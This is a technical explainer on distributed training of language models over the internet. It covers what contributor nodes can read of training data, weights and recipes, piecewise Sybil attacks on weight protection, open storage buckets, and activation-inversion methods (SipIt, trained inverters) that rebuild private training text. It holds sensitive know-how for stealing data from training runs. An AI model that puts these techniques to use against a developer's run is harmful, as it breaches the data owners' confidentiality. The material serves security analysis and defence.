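# What distributed compute contributors can learn about a model's training data, architecture and training recipe

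## Who contributes compute and what a training job sends them

Distributed training over the internet means training a single AI model on computers that belong to many owners, instead of in one company's data centre. The coordinator designs the model and the training run, starts the run, assigns the work and combines the results. Contributors are outside people or firms who connect their graphics processors (GPUs) and carry out part of the arithmetic, for payment, for a share in the result or simply to help. A node is one contributor-owned machine, or a tightly linked group of them.

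Even if the coordinator never gives contributors the finished model, it still has to send them text, or numbers computed from text, along with code for the layers and settings such as the learning rate. Commercial developers usually guard all of this. How much of it a node receives depends on which part of a training step the node performs.

### One training step

A language model is a chain of mathematical functions (its layers) with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights). Before text enters the model, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into words and pieces of words (tokens) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Anyone with the tokeniser can turn the numbers back into text, so a file of tokens is in practice as readable as the original.

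In the forward pass, the first layer looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token. Every later layer takes the vectors from the layer before it and outputs new ones, called activations. The last layer uses the final activations to compute, at each position in the text, the probability that each vocabulary entry is the next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text. The value of −ln p is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 4.6 when p = 0.01. Whichever machine computes the loss therefore needs the tokens as well as the final activations.

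The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse. Each layer receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall for a small change in each number in that output. From this the layer computes the gradients for its weights and its input, and passes the input gradient to the preceding layer. An optimiser then updates the weights. The simplest optimiser replaces each weight w with w − η·g, where g is the weight's gradient and η is the learning rate, which the developer chooses. AdamW, the optimiser used in most of the work below, also keeps two running averages for each weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares.

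At four bytes per number, training a model with 8 billion weights takes 32 gigabytes of memory for the weights, 32 for the gradients and 64 for AdamW's averages, plus more for activations. A high-end consumer GPU has 24 or 32 gigabytes.

### Dividing the step among nodes

Under data parallelism, every node holds the whole model and trains it on different data. In the standard form, the nodes average their gradients after each step. A data centre can do this in under a second, but *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it takes tens of minutes over a home connection for a model of a few billion weights.

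Training runs over the internet therefore communicate less often. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes the usual algorithm, DiLoCo. All nodes start a round with the same weights θ. Node i draws batches from its own data shard, a file with one portion of the training data, and takes H ordinary optimiser steps, which change its weights to θᵢ. The difference θ − θᵢ is the node's pseudo-gradient. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients, apply the average to θ with a second optimiser, and start the next round from the resulting weights. In the INTELLECT-1 run, a node worked alone for about 38 minutes between exchanges. A node joining the run first downloaded the full current state of the model from a node already in it.

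Pipeline parallelism splits the model into stages, each a block of consecutive layers, and each node holds one stage. Avraham and colleagues divide the stages into a head, which also holds the table of token vectors, several body stages, and a tail, which holds the output layer and computes the loss. Activations for each batch pass from head to tail, and gradients with respect to those activations pass back along the same route. Each node uses these gradients to compute weight gradients for its own layers, and the weight gradients never leave the stage. Each stage has several nodes that hold copies of it and average their weights from time to time, so the run is data-parallel within a stage.

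In the system that Avraham and colleagues built, a separate process called the trainer draws the batches and carries activations from one stage to the next. The trainer holds tokens and a complete map of the pipeline but no weights, while each worker holds the weights of one stage and has no access to the map. Pluralis Research, the company behind the system, has since changed this. Its *Training Architecture* describes a design in which head workers stream ready-tokenised shards themselves and every worker sends its output directly to a worker in the next stage. Contributors at the first stage handle readable tokens in both designs, but in the newer one the coordinator assigns them a whole shard.

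The traffic between stages is heavy. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) gives the example of a 7.5-billion-weight model, where the activations for one sequence of about 4,000 tokens come to 67 megabytes. Sending them over a 100-megabit line takes five seconds, and a full forward pass takes about three minutes. The standard remedy, described in *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), cuts this traffic roughly a hundredfold. It constrains certain weight matrices so that each layer's contribution to the activations lies in a small subspace, and a node then sends only the coordinates within that subspace.

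The token vectors themselves do not fit in the subspace. The sending node subtracts a fixed vector for each token before compressing, and the receiving node adds it back:

X = X_compressed · Uᵀ + PE + T_fixed[t]

Here U is the basis of the subspace, PE encodes each token's position, T_fixed is a table that every node stores from the start, and t is the list of token numbers in the batch. The receiving node needs t to pick the right rows of the table. Read literally, the equation means that every middle node receives the tokens of every batch unencrypted. This is an inference from the published formula, and a particular deployment may differ. But the exposure seems hard to avoid, because anything that lets a node select the correct rows of a table it already holds also identifies the tokens. Ramasinghe and colleagues considered confining the token vectors to the subspace, which would remove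 the need for the lookup, but found that it hurt the model's performance.

### Three public runs

Jaghouar and colleagues trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on nodes from 30 compute providers. Up to 14 nodes took part at a time, and each held the whole model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) classes the run as whitelisted, meaning the coordinator chose who could take part.

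Their own run, which trained the 72-billion-weight Covenant-72B, had no whitelist. Anyone could join, but Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors, so participants would be firms or well-funded enthusiasts. Each node again held the whole model. An average of 16.9 nodes, and never more than 20, contributed to each round, and at least 70 distinct participants contributed over the whole run.

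Pluralis's Node-0 trained a model of 7.5 billion weights, split into stages, on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. Snewin counts 303 active participants. Admission was open, although a program called the authorizer admitted the nodes. Pluralis has since run the same kind of training with 8.6 billion weights and 330 contributor nodes. According to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, it did so again in September 2026 with a 13-billion-weight model.

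None of these runs used a recipe that had to be kept secret. Jaghouar and colleagues released their model and its pretraining data, Lidin and colleagues released their model, and Node-0 trained on a public dataset. But a developer who used the same systems to train on a private dataset would send strangers the same kinds of information that these runs did.

### Keeping the weights hidden

With data parallelism, a developer can't keep the model's weights from contributors. Long (2024) points out in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* that if every node has the full weights, one bad actor is enough to extract them. A node that holds only a middle layer can do its work with incoming activations and returning gradients, and doesn't need any other layer's weights.

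Splitting the model does not settle the matter, because a contributor can leave and come back under another name. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, call this a piecewise Sybil attack, a Sybil attack being one in which a single party poses as many. Suppose the attacker owns a fraction p of all nodes, the model has S stages with R copies of each, and the protocol assigns nodes to places at random at every one of T time steps. The chance of having held every stage at least once is then

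[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S

With p = 0.001, R = 10, S = 20 and T = 1,000, which are within the ranges Long and colleagues consider realistic, this comes to 99.9 per cent.

Their defence makes layers from different times incompatible. Take two neighbouring stages, and let V be the last weight matrix of the first and U the first weight matrix of the second. At intervals the first stage generates a random invertible matrix T, sends it to the second, and both fold it into their weights:

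V becomes V·T, and U becomes T⁻¹·U

The product V·U is unchanged, so the whole model computes the same function. But each half now works only with another half that has been through the same sequence of transforms. An attacker who copied the first stage on Monday and the second on Friday lacks the product of all the matrices applied in between, which is needed to fit them together. The nodes discard each T after use, but an owner could keep it. Long and colleagues assume that an attacker has the most recent T, which is enough to match halves copied one step apart. A compulsory two-step wait before joining prevents this.

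Transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models, add each layer's input to its output, which ties together the transforms at a stage's two edges. Long and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need every stage within three consecutive time steps. The probability of this is about (T − 2)(3pR)^S, or roughly 3 in 10²⁸ for the numbers above.

The approximation holds only while 3pR is small, and Long and colleagues suggest keeping it below 0.2. It fails at the far end of their own ranges, where p = 0.01, R = 100 and S = 10, and an attacker would cover all ten stages in about 60 per cent of three-step windows. They propose keeping each machine at the stage it first received, so that no machine gets a new random stage at every step. The protection therefore depends partly on how the coordinator assigns machines to stages.

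The transforms add little overhead. In tests on models of 0.5 and 1 billion weights, 10,000 successive transforms left the quality of predictions unchanged at ordinary 32-bit precision. When the model was answering queries, one transform every 30 seconds added 3 per cent to response time, 0.1 per cent to network traffic and 10 per cent to GPU memory use. During training, one transform every 100 steps added 1.6 per cent to training time and less than 1 per cent to memory use.

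Long and colleagues also tested what an attacker could do with a complete but mismatched set of layers, which they assembled from a 1-billion-weight Llama model. At first the assembled model predicted text about as badly as one with random weights. Training it further to a fixed level of accuracy took at least 60 per cent of the tokens needed to train from scratch, and around 80 per cent for a stricter target.

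The 60 per cent figure may not hold for other runs, because the experiment treated each layer as its own stage and so had a break at every layer boundary. The Pluralis run with 8.6 billion weights had only seven stages, and a model with fewer breaks may be easier to repair. All the tests were simulations on a single machine, and the training tests used models of the GPT-2 family, which are small by current standards. The method also needs an optimiser that keeps no running average of squared gradients, because there is no way to carry such an average through a transform. That rules out AdamW, which Avraham and colleagues used for their run.

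The method protects the compute already spent on training. Long and colleagues state that the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings such as learning rate and layer width) and the datasets can all be open. They measure security as the compute an attacker needs to obtain an equivalent model, divided by the compute used to train the original. If the code and data are public, anyone can retrain the model with the original amount of compute, so the fraction is one and, by this measure, nothing has leaked. Long and colleagues also state that participants can take whatever they receive unprotected, including code and data, and use it elsewhere. The transforms therefore don't protect a developer whose advantage lies in the data or the recipe.

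### What the owner of a node can do

The owner of a node controls its operating system, memory, disk and network connection. Encrypting data in transit does not hide it from the owner, because the node has to decrypt the data before computing with it. Some processors offer partial protection through a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that such an environment can conceal both a program and its input from outsiders, with "important provisos". Without this hardware, it is safest to assume that the owner can copy everything that reaches the machine.

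The mildest adversary is the honest-but-curious contributor, who does the assigned work correctly and keeps a record of everything. Existing checks don't detect this. Node-0 tested whether a node was running the right code, which Snewin calls a weak form of verification. The Covenant-72B validator scored each update by how far it lowered the loss, and penalised nodes whose updates helped more on random data than on the data assigned to them. These checks are meant to catch contributors who skip the work or sabotage it, so someone who trains properly while copying the shard to another disk passes both. Defences against sabotage are also at an early stage, and Pluralis Research's *Overview* of its current system lists protection from hostile peers as future work.

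Several contributors can pool their records, and a Sybil attacker can get the same effect alone by posing as several contributors. Either way, they cover more shards and more stages. Open runs leave an attacker some room to increase what it sees. In the system of Avraham and colleagues, the authorizer places newcomers at whichever stage is short of machines, so an attacker cannot choose its stage, but it can leave and rejoin to try for a different one. Trainers in that system also send more batches to faster workers, so a party with good hardware at the first stage receives more of the text than an equal split among that stage's machines would give it.

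A layer copied in the first week of a run is out of date by the sixth, even without the transforms, because training has changed the weights. The argument that a small attacker can never assemble the model does not apply to the training data, because copied token files don't go out of date, every recorded batch is useful by itself, and the collection only grows.

### What each kind of node receives

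Nodes can also generate text for reinforcement learning, which developers often use to improve a model after pretraining. The model writes attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing the attempts is easy to distribute because it requires no exchange of gradients. Pluralis Research's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes fourteen Macs in four countries that generated attempts from slightly outdated, reduced-precision weights while a single data-centre GPU did the training. Gensyn's *RL Swarm* is open-source software for peer-to-peer reinforcement learning that anyone can join, although its project page lists no official runs under way. A worker that generates text on its own needs a complete copy of the model, so the coordinator can hide the full weights from reinforcement learning workers only by splitting the generation across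 nodes too.

In the table, "readable" describes anything a contributor can use as it arrives. Numbers that depend on hidden information but don't show it directly are marked "derived". The table doesn't address whether a contributor can reconstruct text from activations, which separate experiments have studied. The entries for code are minimums because Avraham and colleagues distribute the trainer and worker in one package, so a contributor at any stage may have the whole system's code on disk.

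| Node | Readable form | Derived form | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replica | Tokens of its own shards; code and weights of the whole model; optimiser settings | Other nodes' data, through their pseudo-gradients or the average of them | Shards that go only to other nodes |
| First stage | Tokens of its batches or shard; code and weights of its own layers; table of token vectors; optimiser settings | Later layers, through returning gradients | Weights of other stages |
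| Middle stage | Code and weights of its own layers; optimiser settings; token numbers, if the run uses subspace compression as published | Text and earlier layers, through activations; later layers, through returning gradients | Weights of other stages; tokens, if the compression does not require them |
| Last stage | Tokens that serve as the correct answers; the loss; code and weights of its own layers and the output layer; optimiser settings | Earlier layers, through activations | Weights of other stages |
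| Reinforcement learning worker | Tasks or prompts; its own attempts; complete weights, unless the coordinator splits generation across nodes | The trainer's updates, through the differences between successive versions of the weights | Pretraining text; gradients; the optimiser's running averages |

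## How training text reaches contributors' machines

The developer filters a collection of raw text, such as web pages, to remove duplicates, spam and anything else it considers unhelpful. A tokeniser turns the remaining text into token numbers, and a packing program joins the numbers into data shards. The coordinator uploads the shards to a server and assigns some to each node. Each node downloads its assigned shards to its own disk and feeds them to the GPU in batches.

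Contributors therefore receive only the text the developer selected and don't see what the developer discarded. For INTELLECT-1, Jaghouar and colleagues also shuffled the data. Some of their source files grouped similar text together, so they sampled at random from 12 streams of data and wrote new shards. Shuffling helps training, but it also makes each shard more representative of the whole dataset, so the data mixture is easier to estimate.

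### Packing text into shards

Anthony (2025), in *How Megatron Builds and Pulls from Datasets*, describes the packing step in Megatron, Nvidia's training library. Megatron writes the tokenised documents one after another into one large file. A much smaller index file records where each sequence starts, how long it is and where documents begin and end. Megatron then cuts the tokens into samples of fixed length, for example 2,048 tokens, so a sample may contain the end of one document and the start of the next. It shuffles the data by rearranging lists of positions, without moving the text.

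The Kempner Institute's *Prepare tokenized data* describes an even simpler format, in which shards are plain arrays of token numbers. Each number takes two bytes if the vocabulary has up to 65,535 entries, and four if it is larger. Covenant-72B's tokeniser has 262,208 entries, so the model's 1.1 trillion training tokens would take up about 4.4 terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard disk.

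### Why tokenising is not encryption

The tokeniser of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, turns "Hello, world!" into four numbers:

15496, 11, 995, 0

A program reverses this by looking up each number in the vocabulary. Entry 15496 is "Hello", 11 is the comma, 995 is "world" with a space in front, and 0 is the exclamation mark. Joining these entries gives the original text exactly.

Contributors can usually decode tokenised text because the tokeniser, unlike an encryption key, is a table that its developer has published. Covenant-72B used the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 3, and INTELLECT-1 used that of Meta's Llama 3. The contributor's software also often downloads the table. For example, the download script in *Data setup*, the instructions for the model-training challenge Parameter Golf, fetches the tokenised shards and the tokeniser from the same place.

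A coordinator could use a private vocabulary, because a node that receives text already converted to token numbers can train without knowing what the numbers stand for. But this would only be a substitution cipher, in which each number always replaces the same word or punctuation mark. The most frequent number would probably be a comma or "the", and the numbers that tend to appear next to each other would help identify the rest. A contributor with many millions of tokens would have far more text than is usually needed to break such a cipher.

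### How four systems delivered their data

For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues tokenised all the data in advance and put the shards on object storage, a cloud service that stores files and serves them over the web. The nodes, which they call peers, downloaded shards before they needed them and replaced used ones in the background. This meant peers didn't have to tokenise during training. It also kept the assignment of shards consistent, which mattered for checking whether a peer had trained on the right data.

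INTELLECT-1 ran on the Prime framework. According to the instructions that Prime Intellect (2024) published with it, a node either streams its data from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, or downloads the data beforehand. The person operating the node enters how many parts to divide the dataset into and which part the node should use. The example in the instructions is part 5 of 12.

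In *A Step-by-Step Walkthrough of Decentralized LLM Training on AMD GPUs*, Basit and Jassani (2025) used the same framework with files in Parquet, a common format for tables. Each machine also downloaded a tokeniser from Hugging Face, which suggests that machines tokenise the text themselves under Prime. If so, contributors receive ordinary text and don't need to decode it.

Psyche is a training network built by the company Nous Research. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that a coordinating program on a blockchain issues a random seed, a number from which every node can calculate the same random choices. The seed determines which data the nodes train on, and they fetch that data from a provider, which can be a web server, a server that uses a direct TCP connection, or a folder on the node. If the provider is a folder, every contributor keeps its own copy of the training data. Psyche's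 first large run trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, on public web text and code.

In Node-0, the trainers handled the data, so workers didn't need to download shards. Snewin doesn't say who operated the trainers. If Pluralis ran all of them, contributors saw only what reached their own stage. A contributor who ran a trainer would have seen the full text of every batch that trainer handled.

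### Whether a node can fetch other nodes' shards

An assignment specifies which data a node should train on. It limits what the node's owner can read only if the server refuses requests for any other data. The published descriptions of these systems don't mention such a refusal.

Under Prime, a node's owner could change the part number from 5 to 6 to download a different part of the data, or set the number of parts to one to download all of it. Basit and Jassani treat a full copy on every node as one of the normal options. In that case, the part numbers only keep two nodes from training on the same text. The data mix for INTELLECT-1 contained more than 6 trillion tokens, of which the run used 1 trillion. A node that did a fourteenth of the training would have used about 71 billion tokens, but its owner could download the whole mix. This did no harm because the data were public.

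A Psyche data server could reject requests that fall outside a node's assignment, but Nous Research does not describe such a check. If the data sit in a folder on each node, there are no requests for a server to check.

The published Covenant-72B report does not specify whether peers could download shards not assigned to them. About two months before the run began, Anthony, a co-author of the report, wrote a note describing one design under consideration. The developers would upload the whole dataset to a storage bucket, a kind of shared online folder, as one data file with its index. They would give contributors the bucket's address and access keys, the tokeniser and the random seed. Each contributor's software would request only the parts of the file it needed, but as described, the same keys would give access to the whole file. Each contributor would also keep a local copy of the index,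 which would show the length of every document in the dataset, including those the contributor never downloaded. This was a proposal, and the run may have worked differently.

The scoring system used in that run, Gauntlet, also makes strict limits awkward because it gives peers a financial reason to fetch text beyond their assignment. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) explains that Gauntlet chooses data for each peer from a seed, the peer's identity and the round number. The peer must train on this data but may add more, and more data earns a higher score. In a simulation, a peer that trained on 800,000 tokens per round clearly outranked one that trained on the standard 400,000.

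Checking contributors' work spreads the training data to more machines. A Gauntlet validator needs access to the whole training set because its tests use random data as well as assigned data. The validator need not belong to the developer. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the run, describes validators as participants who stake cryptocurrency. Psyche's designers plan to catch cheats by having one node repeat another's work, which gives both nodes the same text. When a node drops out, Psyche also has the remaining nodes retrain on its data.

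### Text at both ends of a pipeline

In a pipeline, the first stage works from the input tokens, and the last stage compares the model's predictions with the target tokens. Inputs and targets are almost the same text. To make a sample of 2,048 tokens, Megatron reads 2,049. It drops the last one to get the inputs and the first one to get the targets. If the four tokens of "Hello, world!" were a complete sample, they would split like this:

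| | Tokens | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, for the first stage | 15496, 11, 995 | Hello, world |
| Targets, for the last stage | 11, 995, 0 | , world! |

The owner of a last-stage node can therefore read everything except the first token of each sample.

If the coordinator kept the targets and computed the loss itself, the last stage would have to send back a score for every vocabulary entry at every position. With Covenant-72B's vocabulary and samples of 2,048 tokens, that is 537 million numbers per sample, or 2.1 gigabytes at four bytes each. Sending them over a 100-megabit connection would take almost three minutes.

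Even then the targets would leak, because the last stage needs a gradient in return. If the model gives vocabulary entry v a probability of p_v, the gradient of the loss with respect to that entry's score is

p_v − 1 if v is the correct token, and p_v if it is not

Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the only negative number at each position marks the correct token. To hide the text, the coordinator has to run the first and last stages of the pipeline on its own machines. With subspace compression as published, that is not enough, because the middle stages also receive the token IDs.

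### How much of the training set one party sees

In each round of the Covenant-72B run, a peer took 30 training steps, each on 192 samples of 2,048 tokens:

192 × 2,048 × 30 = 11,796,480 tokens

At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, this is nearly nine million words, or about a hundred novels. A round lasted about 21 minutes, so a peer that worked all day would have processed about 800 million tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 3.2 gigabytes of data.

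The actual token counts varied, and Covenant AI could only estimate them, because peers sent back just pseudo-gradients and could speed up their own machines. In an earlier run by the same developers, 15 peers training on 400,000 tokens in each of 20,000 rounds would have processed 120 billion tokens at the default settings. Lidin and colleagues estimated the actual total at between 100 and 200 billion.

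Some contributors also received data without affecting the model. An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round of the Covenant-72B run, 7.5 more than the system used. The peers whose updates were not used had still downloaded their shards.

A node that downloads data ahead of time holds text it has not yet trained on, and may never train on if it leaves. The amount depends partly on shard size. *Data pipeline*, a guide to the Parameter Golf data, describes a format in which 10 billion tokens fill 100 shards, or 100 million tokens per shard. A Covenant-72B peer would take more than eight rounds to train on one shard of that size.

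#### The coverage formula

Suppose a node processes a share p of the training set in each pass, and the coordinator draws that share afresh at random every time. The chance that a given document misses the node is 1 − p in one pass and (1 − p)^E in E passes. The expected share of the training set that the node has seen at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^E

Each contributor sees more of the training text when the text is redistributed on every pass. With 20 equal nodes, p is 5 per cent, and each node sees about 19 per cent of the text over four passes. A node that keeps the same portion in every pass, as a Prime node does when its operator leaves the two numbers unchanged, sees only 5 per cent.

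Contributors can see the largest share of the text that a developer repeats during training. Many developers go through most of their web text only once and repeat the sources they want the model to learn more from. For Consilience, Nous Research made five passes over about 0.2 trillion tokens of code, for a total of 1 trillion. If text were randomly reassigned to nodes on each pass, a node with a 5 per cent share would see about 5 per cent of the web text in such a run but 23 per cent of the code.

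#### Several identities

A Sybil attacker raises p by taking more places. This table assumes 20 equal places whose data do not overlap within a pass:

| Places held | Share per pass (p) | Seen after 4 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 25% | 68% |
| 10 | 50% | 94% |

Assignments in the Covenant-72B run could overlap, which would lower these figures a little. Five identities that each drew 5 per cent of the data independently would together receive 23 per cent in one pass, compared with 25 per cent in the table.

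Gauntlet is designed to discourage people from registering several times to collect several payments for the same work. It gives each peer different data to train on and makes payment rise with the square of a peer's score. If someone split their hardware among ten identities and each scored a tenth as much, the ten together would earn a tenth of what a single peer would.

This discourages people who want the money, but someone who wants the data benefits from adding identities, because each new one receives different text. Low scores can't prevent this collection, because a peer has to download its data before it can submit anything for the validator to judge. They can still make an attack more expensive. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to Covenant AI's training network, says that contributors who ran only the default software lost their registration. To stay for a whole run, an attacker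 would need to do competitive work under every identity, which in the Covenant-72B run required at least eight data-centre GPUs per identity.

In a pipeline, p is a party's share of the work at one end, however large the rest of the network is. Snewin writes that stages in practice have far fewer than 50 to 100 nodes. If the first stage has 20 equal workers, each sees 5 per cent of the text per pass. A party with one worker at each end has two chances per pass to see each sample. If the system routes batches independently at the two ends, the party's coverage after E passes is 1 − (1 − p)^(2E). With p at 5 per cent and four passes, this is 34 per cent.

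#### An open storage bucket

All these figures assume that nodes receive only the data the coordinator assigns them. If one set of keys gives access to the whole storage bucket, a single contributor can copy the entire training set without waiting for more passes over the data or registering a second identity.

At 500 megabits per second, a contributor could download the 4.4 terabytes of Covenant-72B's training tokens in about 20 hours. Lidin and colleagues limited each peer to that download speed when they measured how quickly peers exchanged updates. The set for the model's annealing phase, a late stage of training on higher-quality data, contains 14.2 billion tokens, or 57 gigabytes, and would take about 15 minutes at the same speed.

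## Recovering training text from activations passed between machines

If the coordinator runs the first and last stages itself, and the compression between stages doesn't require token IDs, a middle node never receives text, but it does receive an activation vector for every token position in the batch. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16-bit precision. The vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so 17 bits are enough to identify a token. The vector must also carry context for later layers, but it has ample room for both.

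Running the same text through the same weights produces the same activations every time, so anyone who can run the earlier layers can test a guess about the text by checking whether it produces the activations they received.

### Whether two texts can share the same activations

Testing guesses would be inconclusive if different texts often produced identical activations. Some parts of a transformer do discard information. For example, normalisation rescales vectors, so many different inputs give the same output. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the model as a whole almost never maps two texts to the same place. Let r(s; θ) be the final activation at the last token of text s, in a model with weights θ. Suppose the developer draws the initial weights from a continuous random distribution and then takes any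 finite number of gradient-descent steps. With probability one, for all texts that fit in the model's context window,

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which the activation at each position depends only on the token at that position and the ones before it.

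In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two texts and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because a transformer is built from sums, products, exponentials and similar operations. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume, which a random draw of weights has zero probability of landing in. They give one setting of the weights at which the two texts' activations differ, so the function is not zero everywhere. They then show that a gradient step can't map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume, so training doesn't make the two texts' activations identical.

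The proof covers plain and mini-batch gradient descent but not AdamW, and it does not rule out activations that differ too little to tell apart. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also searched finished models for collisions, which they defined as two texts whose activations are less than 0.000001 apart. They compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 texts and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between any two texts' activations was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end.

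### Rebuilding a text one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, SipIt, which recovers the tokens in order. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "the", "cat" and "sat", and the hidden text is "the cat sat". The activations below are invented and have two numbers each:

| Position | Received | Computed for "the" | Computed for "cat" | Computed for "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
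| 1 | (0.2, 0.9) | **(0.2, 0.9)** | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4) |
| 2, after "the" | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.8) | **(0.6, 0.3)** | (0.4, 0.5) |
| 3, after "the cat" | (0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.8, 0.2) | **(0.3, 0.6)** |

The attacker runs each of the three words through the earlier layers and finds that only "the" produces the first activation. It then tries "the the", "the cat" and "the sat", and compares the results with the second activation. After a third round it has the whole text. This takes at most 3 × 3 = 9 trials, while there are 27 possible three-word texts. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, it takes at most about a million trials, compared with roughly 10⁹⁴ possible texts.

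SipIt uses gradients to try the most likely tokens first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took about 65 minutes. SipIt also recovered every token of 10-token prompts from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to four bits, after trying about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary at each position.

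Each trial runs the earlier layers, so the attacker needs the weights of all those layers as they were when they produced the activations. The attacker also needs the activation at every position, which a pipeline node receives during normal training.

Recovering text in bulk this way is slow. The Llama prompts took about nine minutes each, or 55 seconds per token. At that rate, one GPU would need about 20 years to recover the 11.8 million tokens that a Covenant-72B peer trained on in a single round. A faster approach is to train a second model, called an inverter, to translate activations directly into text.

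### The Activation Inversion Attack

Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, tested such an inverter against pipeline training. In their scenario, a user fine-tunes a public model on private text, with the layers divided into six stages. The honest-but-curious owner of the third stage records the activations received from the second.

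The attacker downloads the same public model, runs WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through the layers of the first two stages, and saves each text with the activations it produces. These pairs are the shadow dataset. The attacker then trains an inverter with the same architecture as the victim model, except that it has 12 layers and takes activations as input instead of tokens. Finally, the attacker feeds the recorded activations from the private run into the inverter.

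This works because fine-tuning changes the model's activations fairly little. For the same text, the cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning was close to 100 per cent in early layers and above 50 per cent in later ones. To make the test harder, Dai and colleagues trained the victim models for five passes over the private data, so that they would overfit and differ more from the public version.

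The attack was tested on three models and four datasets: scientific papers from arXiv, web pages from OpenWebText, the mixed collection The Pile, and invented personal records. The output was scored with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and equals 1 for identical texts. Across the three models, scores were 0.96 to 0.98 on The Pile, 0.93 to 0.95 on OpenWebText, 0.88 to 0.92 on arXiv and 0.79 to 0.84 on the personal records.

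For the personal records, Dai and colleagues also counted how often the inverter got all the letters and digits of an item right, ignoring spaces and punctuation:

| Item | GPT2-XL | Bloom-7B1 | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Street address | 56% | 57% | 41% |
| Email address | 55% | 62% | 42% |
| Phone number | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| Fax number | 25% | 48% | 20% |
| UUID (a long random identifier) | 17% | 4% | 10% |

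In their introduction, Dai and colleagues attribute the 62 per cent figure for email addresses to GPT2-XL, but their results table lists it under Bloom-7B1. Social security numbers were recovered correctly 76 per cent of the time for GPT2-XL and 38 per cent for LLaMA3-8B.

Most failures were near misses. For long strings such as phone numbers and UUIDs, the inverter typically recovered over 80 per cent of the characters. One wrong digit makes a phone number useless, but an article with a few wrong words is still readable. For a developer who wants to protect ordinary prose, the ROUGE-L scores therefore matter more than the table.

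Dai and colleagues also tried to extract the same records by prompting the finished model, even supplying the rest of a person's record as a hint. The best attempt recovered 18 per cent of email addresses from Bloom-7B1 and none from LLaMA3-8B. So a contributor who watches the activations can learn much more about the training data than someone who only queries the finished model.

The attack worked less well when the attacker held a later stage of the pipeline, because fine-tuning had changed the later activations more. Dai and colleagues measured the attack's performance with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss and equals 1 for perfect prediction. Perplexity stayed below 40 even at layers where the similarity had dropped under 60 per cent. The text recovered from those layers was clumsy, but an attacker could still learn some of the original content from it.

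Inverters performed far worse when their architecture differed from the victim's. Against LLaMA3-8B on OpenWebText, an inverter with the Llama architecture had a perplexity of 4, while one built like Mistral had 447 and one built like Qwen2.5 had 549. All three had done well on the shadow dataset, so the Mistral and Qwen2.5 versions had learned the task but couldn't transfer it to the fine-tuned model. Needing a matching architecture gives a developer little protection, because a contributor runs the code for its own layers and can copy their design.

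### Attacks on shared inference

Related experiments test attacks on models that run across several machines to answer queries. In split inference, a user's device runs the first few layers and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. Petals, an open system for shared inference, spreads the layers across volunteers' machines. In both, a machine receives activations from layers it doesn't run, just as a middle stage does in training.

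*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that starts from a blank input and adjusts it by gradient descent until it reproduces the observed activations. This becomes unstable for deep layers, so there the attack searches over combinations of a few thousand basis vectors, which keeps the gradients manageable. The paper also gives two methods for attackers who don't have the target's weights. If the target is a modified version of a public model, the attacker works with the public model. Otherwise, the attacker trains an inverter on their own texts and the activations those texts produce in the target.

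In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) simplified the approach by optimising all positions at once and choosing tokens only at the end. They found that this was about six times faster than SipIt on short prompts and just as accurate. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered text from GPT-2's last layer. Their attacker can detect its own mistakes by feeding the recovered tokens back through the model, because the resulting activations stop matching the recorded ones at the first wrong token. Most errors were in common function words, and the attacker recovered content words almost perfectly.

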